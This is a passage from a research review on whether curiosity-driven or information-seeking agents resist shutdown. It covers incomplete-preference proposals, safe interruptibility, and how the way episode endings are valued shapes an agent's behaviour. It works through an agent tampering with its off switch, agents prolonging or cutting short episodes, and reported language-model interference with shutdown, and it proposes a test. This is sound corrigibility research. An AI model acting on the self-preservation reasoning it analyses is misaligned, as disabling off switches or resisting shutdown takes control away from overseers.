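The obvious danger is that the agent will misbehave to provoke a shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that operators respond to misbehavior with a slow shutdown, reducing the agent's computing power until it can do very little but delaying the full shutdown. The agent would then reach its goal more slowly by misbehaving than by doing the work. They concede that the agent might not be corrigible in the wider sense, because it could resist attempts to give it a different goal.

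Thornley's 2025 proposal leaves more of the original agent intact. It drops the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. The agent prefers one life to another only when both have the same length, and has no preference between lives of different lengths. Unlike indifference, this lack of preference remains when one of the lives is made slightly better or worse. Such an information-seeker would prefer 5 bits to 4 in a life of ten steps, but would have no preference between 5 bits in ten steps and 500 in a thousand. Given some further conditions, it acts as if it couldn't affect how long it will live.

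Suppose such an agent has three questions worth 1 bit each and three steps to ask them, but there is an 80% chance that its operators will shut it down after the first step. It could use that step to tamper with its off switch, which would reduce the chance of shutdown to 10% (own calculation).

| Plan | Bits if the life is short | Bits if the life is long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
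| Tamper first | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary information-seeker tampers with the switch because tampering scores 1.8 and carrying on scores 1.4. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each length. Carrying on is better at both lengths, so the agent does not tamper.

Thorstad compares this reasoning to the bad argument that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you end up in jail, you will be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. The agent similarly ignores the effect of its actions on how long it will live. Thorstad reports that Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way in small grid worlds, where they collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of life. But the agents were no more likely to choose a longer life when it gave access to more coins, and a designer can make that loss as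 large as they like by adding coins. A knowledge-seeker that behaved this way would give up discoveries that only a longer life allows. It would still value only information gain, but it would no longer maximize the total.

### Interruptions

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed a method called safe interruptibility. As *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) presents it, an interruption replaces the agent's chosen action with one that the operators prescribe. The probability of an interruption may grow toward 1 over time, but operators must not interrupt the agent constantly. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes the aim more simply: the agent should neither seek nor avoid interruptions. It tests for this with a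 button that lets the agent disable interruptions.

Whether a learning agent has this property depends on how it values its actions. Q-learning, a standard method, values an action as if the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa, a similar method, uses the action the agent actually takes next, including any that operators force on it. Suppose a direct route leads to a place where the best next action is worth 1, but operators interrupt the agent there half the time and force an action worth 0. The route is then worth 1 under Q-learning and 0.5 under Sarsa. If a detour worth 0.8 avoids the interruptions, the Sarsa agent takes it and the Q-learning agent doesn't (own calculation). *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that a simple modification can sometimes make methods like Sarsa safely interruptible too.

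The change affects only how the agent learns, so information gain could in principle remain its sole goal. But a universal knowledge-seeker plans with a model of its environment instead of learning the value of actions by trial and error. That model includes the operators and their interruptions, so the Q-learning result doesn't carry over (own inference).

The method also does not extend to permanent shutdown, because it relies on a next step whose value Q-learning can estimate as if the interruption had not happened, and shutdown leaves no next step. A knowledge-seeker also loses much less from a pause than from permanent shutdown. If its time steps stop during the pause, it resumes with the same beliefs and open questions, and has lost nothing unless the world changed in the meantime. It could let its operators pause it repeatedly and still resist a shutdown it expected to be permanent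 (own inference).

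## What do curiosity-driven agents that have been built do about termination?

The difference between a pause and a permanent shutdown also matters for the curious agents that researchers have built, because nearly all of them run in simulators that restart. Most of these agents are only loosely related to the ones in the theory, but their programmers, like the theorists, must choose what value to give whatever comes after an ending. The agents' behavior depends heavily on that value.

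### Knowledge-seekers in a maze without a fatal tile

The closest relatives of the theoretical agents are the three knowledge-seekers that Aslanides and colleagues ran in simulated mazes. They differ from the reward agent in the same software only in their utility functions. The runs measured what share of the reachable tiles an agent had visited. Aslanides gives the averages after 200 steps, with one standard deviation:

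| Score | Agent knows the layout but not the dispenser's place | Agent has to learn the layout too |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77% ± 21 | 99% ± 1 |
| Square | 66% ± 27 | 87% ± 8 |
| Shannon entropy | 66% ± 30 | 73% ± 10 |

None of these runs could end early. The mazes in the 2017 paper contain only empty tiles, walls and dispensers. Aslanides's software also has a trap tile, a death state with a low reward, but the knowledge-seekers ran in a maze without one.

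The only experiment about traps used a reward-maximizing agent that began almost certain, wrongly, that the tiles next to it were traps. The penalty was 1 per step for waiting and would have been 5 per step in a trap, so the agent stayed in its corner for the whole run. If traps had instead ended the agent's percepts, entering one would have been worth 0, and the agent would have stepped onto a neighboring tile to escape the penalty for waiting (own inference).

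Adding traps to the knowledge-seekers' maze would not have tested much. In one of the two models, the agent knows where every trap is from the start. In the other, an agent that knows a tile isn't a wall assigns zero probability to a trap there, so it would walk in without expecting one. A maze with known traps would still be worth running. The information-seeking agent should avoid them until it finds the dispenser. After that it moves at random, so it would eventually enter a trap (own inference).

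A shortcut that Aslanides used to halve the computing time would matter more. The code replaces information gain with minus the entropy of the agent's beliefs after each step, which changes what a score of zero means. Suppose the agent is in the world of eight environments and looks six steps ahead without discounting (own calculation).

| Plan | Information gain | Minus the remaining entropy |
|---|---|---|
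| Ask questions | 3 | −3 |
| Idle | 0 | −18 |
| Enter a known trap | 0 | −18 |
| End the percepts | 0 | 0 |

Both scores favor asking questions in a maze that never ends. If a simulator ended runs and counted the missing steps as zero, the second score would make the agent prefer the run ending over learning anything, as the original square score does.

### When game over counts as zero

Most reinforcement learning divides an agent's experience into episodes. When a game ends, the simulator sends an end-of-episode signal, which programmers usually call "done". A learner normally estimates the value of a step as

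$$r+\gamma V(s'),$$

the reward plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$. When it receives the signal, it drops the second term. The future after the ending is then worth 0, as it is when a reward agent's percepts stop.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues removed the signal that marks the end of an episode, so that curiosity would not be mixed up with a bonus for survival. They trained agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games, without showing them any game score. The only reward was prediction error, the squared distance between the features of the next screen and the agent's prediction of them. Because this reward is never negative, an agent trained with the signal would have had a reason to stay alive even where it had little left to discover. Burda and colleagues note that a reward of 1 for every step alive is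 enough for a high score in Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. With negative rewards, an agent would try to end the episode as quickly as possible.

Without the signal, the learner values the restarted game like any other situation. Suppose an agent expects a curiosity reward of 0.6 per step if it plays on. A restart would bring ten familiar steps worth 0.1 each, then 0.6 per step again. With a discount factor of 0.9 the values are (own calculation):

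| Rewards | Play on | Game over, with the signal | Game over, without the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they are | 6 | 0 | 2.74 |
| With 1 subtracted from each | −4 | 0 | −7.26 |

With the signal, the shift makes the agent seek game over instead of avoiding it. Without the signal, playing on is better by 3.26 in both rows.

The curious agents still avoided dying. Burda and colleagues say this is because death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the agent hits more of them, and losing the last life brings back the familiar full wall. One version of the agent scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, although in a few, such as Atlantis, a curious agent could do worse than random. The explanation is plausible, but high scores alone can't confirm it, because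 in Breakout the same hits produce both points and new patterns.

### Curiosity that continues after game over

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) compared the two ways of treating an ending in Montezuma's Revenge, a game full of deadly obstacles, with 24 rooms in its first level. The curiosity reward uses two neural networks. One has fixed random weights and turns each screen into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, and the reward is its prediction error, which is high on unfamiliar screens. The agent's future curiosity rewards stopped at game over in the episodic setting and continued into the next game in the non-episodic setting.

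Without any reward from the game, the non-episodic agent found more rooms and scored more points than the episodic agent. With a discount factor of 0.999, one non-episodic run found 21 rooms, and four of the five runs reached a best score of 6,700. The paper plots the episodic agent's lower results but does not give exact figures. When the researchers added the game's rewards, non-episodic curiosity still led to more rooms, but the average score was about the same.

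They explain the difference with a player, Alice, who suspects that a tricky maneuver leads to a secret room. Suppose she has a 30% chance of reaching the room, and that the room is worth 10 to her curiosity, a restart 3, and playing safe 4 (own calculation). If game over counts as zero, the attempt is worth $0.3\cdot10=3$, so she plays safe. If her curiosity continues into the next game, the attempt is worth $3+0.7\cdot3=5.1$, so she tries it. Counting the ending as zero makes a curious player too cautious, the timidity Ring and Orseau expected of a mortal knowledge-seeker.

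Burda and colleagues kept the game's own rewards episodic for the opposite reason. If those rewards also continued past game over, an agent could collect a reward near the start, get itself killed, and repeat this endlessly. It would seek game over even if every reward in the cycle were positive, because restarting makes the reward available again. An information-seeker that kept its memory would have no such reason to restart, since it would learn nothing from a second visit (own inference).

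Two details from these runs resemble the theory's predictions about risk. The curiosity reward often jumped when the agent lost a life, much as an informative death percept adds to an agent's score. And once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such situations may be rewarding because they are hard to reach, and so rare in the agent's experience. A score that is higher for improbable percepts similarly makes surviving a risk attractive. But the agent also received game rewards and could always start again, so the parallel is loose at best.

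### How the sign of the reward changes an episode's length

The clearest evidence that the zero matters comes from agents that imitate an expert. They aren't curious, but they learn from a reward that a program generates. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied methods in which a network called a discriminator estimates the probability $D$ that an action came from the expert and not from the learner. The learner gets more reward when its action looks more like the expert's, and the steps after an episode implicitly count as zero reward. Three common formulas turn $D$ into a reward, and the third column gives their values when the discriminator can't tell the expert from the learner (own calculation, with natural logarithms).

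| Reward | Sign | Value at $D=\tfrac12$ | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | Always positive | 0.69 | The learner prolongs the episode |
| $\log D$ | Always negative | −0.69 | The learner cuts the episode short |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | Either | 0 | The learner often stops early at the start of training, when $D$ is low |

Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate the first row with an expert who reaches a goal in two steps. A learner can instead take the first step, go back, and take it again before finishing. Their rewards are 0.3 for the first step, 0.477 for the last and nearly 0 for going back. With a discount factor of 0.99, the learner gets a higher total reward from the detour than from the expert's route (1.06 versus 0.77, own calculation).

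They also fixed the discriminator at ½, so the learner received the same positive reward at every step, whatever it did. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the learner still scored about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's score, without any demonstrations. By learning to keep the episode going, it outscored a standard method that copies the expert's actions.

Theorems 7 and 8 would lead us to expect these results, which occurred in ordinary software with no universal mixture. The remedy used by Kostrikov and colleagues also fits the theory. They add an explicit state for "the episode is over" and let the discriminator learn a reward for it, so the agent is rewarded for endings that the expert also reached. In tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, an agent with the always-positive reward failed completely without this state, even with 600 human demonstrations,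 but soon learned to imitate the humans when the state was added.

### Work since 2018

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that have no task reward and try to keep their future actions and situations as varied as possible, as measured by entropy. They avoid death states, where only one action remains forever, because future entropy there is zero. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, argues that the seemingly purposeful behavior of such agents depends on a "survival instinct" hidden in the way the modeler divides the system into actions and states. On that view, the avoidance comes from the modeler's choice as much as from the goal. The same agent would not avoid a death state that kept producing varied situations.

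*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves a result for a simple case, a memory task in which an episode ends at the first wrong answer. If the curiosity bonus is never negative and depends only on what the agent has observed, lasting longer never lowers the total bonus. Under the paper's conditions, curiosity and the task reward then favor exactly the same behavior, so an experimenter couldn't tell from the best policy which of the two led the agent to prolong the episode.

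When rewards are sparse, termination with zero reward may not deter an agent at all. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) note that death gives the agent no direct feedback, and they add a fear-like reward that makes it avoid terminal states. An agent that expects almost no reward from continuing loses almost nothing by dying (own inference), so its designers have to build in an aversion to death.

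Designers sometimes want an agent to avoid being stopped. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, trained agents with a penalty of 1 whenever a supervisor pressed an emergency stop. In one simulation, the supervisor stopped a landing craft if it came down too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground. An agent trained with their method, which also keeps the agent close to an earlier policy, landed the craft.

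Researchers have also built agents that pursue information gain more directly. The agent in *CIG* (2026) has no task reward and tries only to collect the experience that will teach it the most about how its environment works. The paper criticizes earlier methods for scoring each step of a plan independently, which gives every step full credit even when several teach some of the same things. An agent that counts one discovery twice would also overestimate how much information it would lose by being terminated (own inference). *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that curiosity rewards should fade to zero once the agent understands its surroundings, so that they don't distract it from its task.

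Whether information gain fades depends on what the agent is learning about. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. An agent rewarded for learning the current state of the world, rather than its fixed rules, gains $\ln 6$ nats (about 2.6 bits) from every throw, however many times the die is thrown. Its stake in continuing to run would therefore stay constant, like an entropy-seeker's. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a single environment in which prediction error, information gain and two other kinds of curiosity reward can each lead an agent to gather less useful information than it could have. Evidence about agents that seek prediction error is therefore a poor guide to what an information-seeker would do, and even information gain doesn't guarantee the best exploration.

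### A restart is not a shutdown

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses "mortal" only for agents that can enter a state they cannot continue from and that no outside reset can undo. The game-playing agents are not mortal in this sense. They learn to avoid death by dying many times and carrying what they learned into the next game, which an agent facing permanent shutdown cannot do.

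The game agents also couldn't plan to disable an off switch. They learn by trial and error which moves tend to earn reward, and their games contain no such switch. The knowledge-seekers in the maze do plan, but only six steps ahead, and the maze contains nothing for them to protect. Recent reports of language models interfering with shutdown don't show how purely curiosity-driven agents would behave, since nobody trained those models to value only information.

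No published experiment seems to have directly tested the argument for resistance. A test would need an agent whose objective is information gain, a permanent termination that it can foresee, and an action that prevents the termination but takes time away from exploring. A maze in which a trapdoor opens after twenty steps unless the agent uses a few of them to bolt it shut would be enough (own suggestion). The theory predicts that the agent would bolt the trapdoor while it still had enough left to discover, but not once it had mapped the maze.
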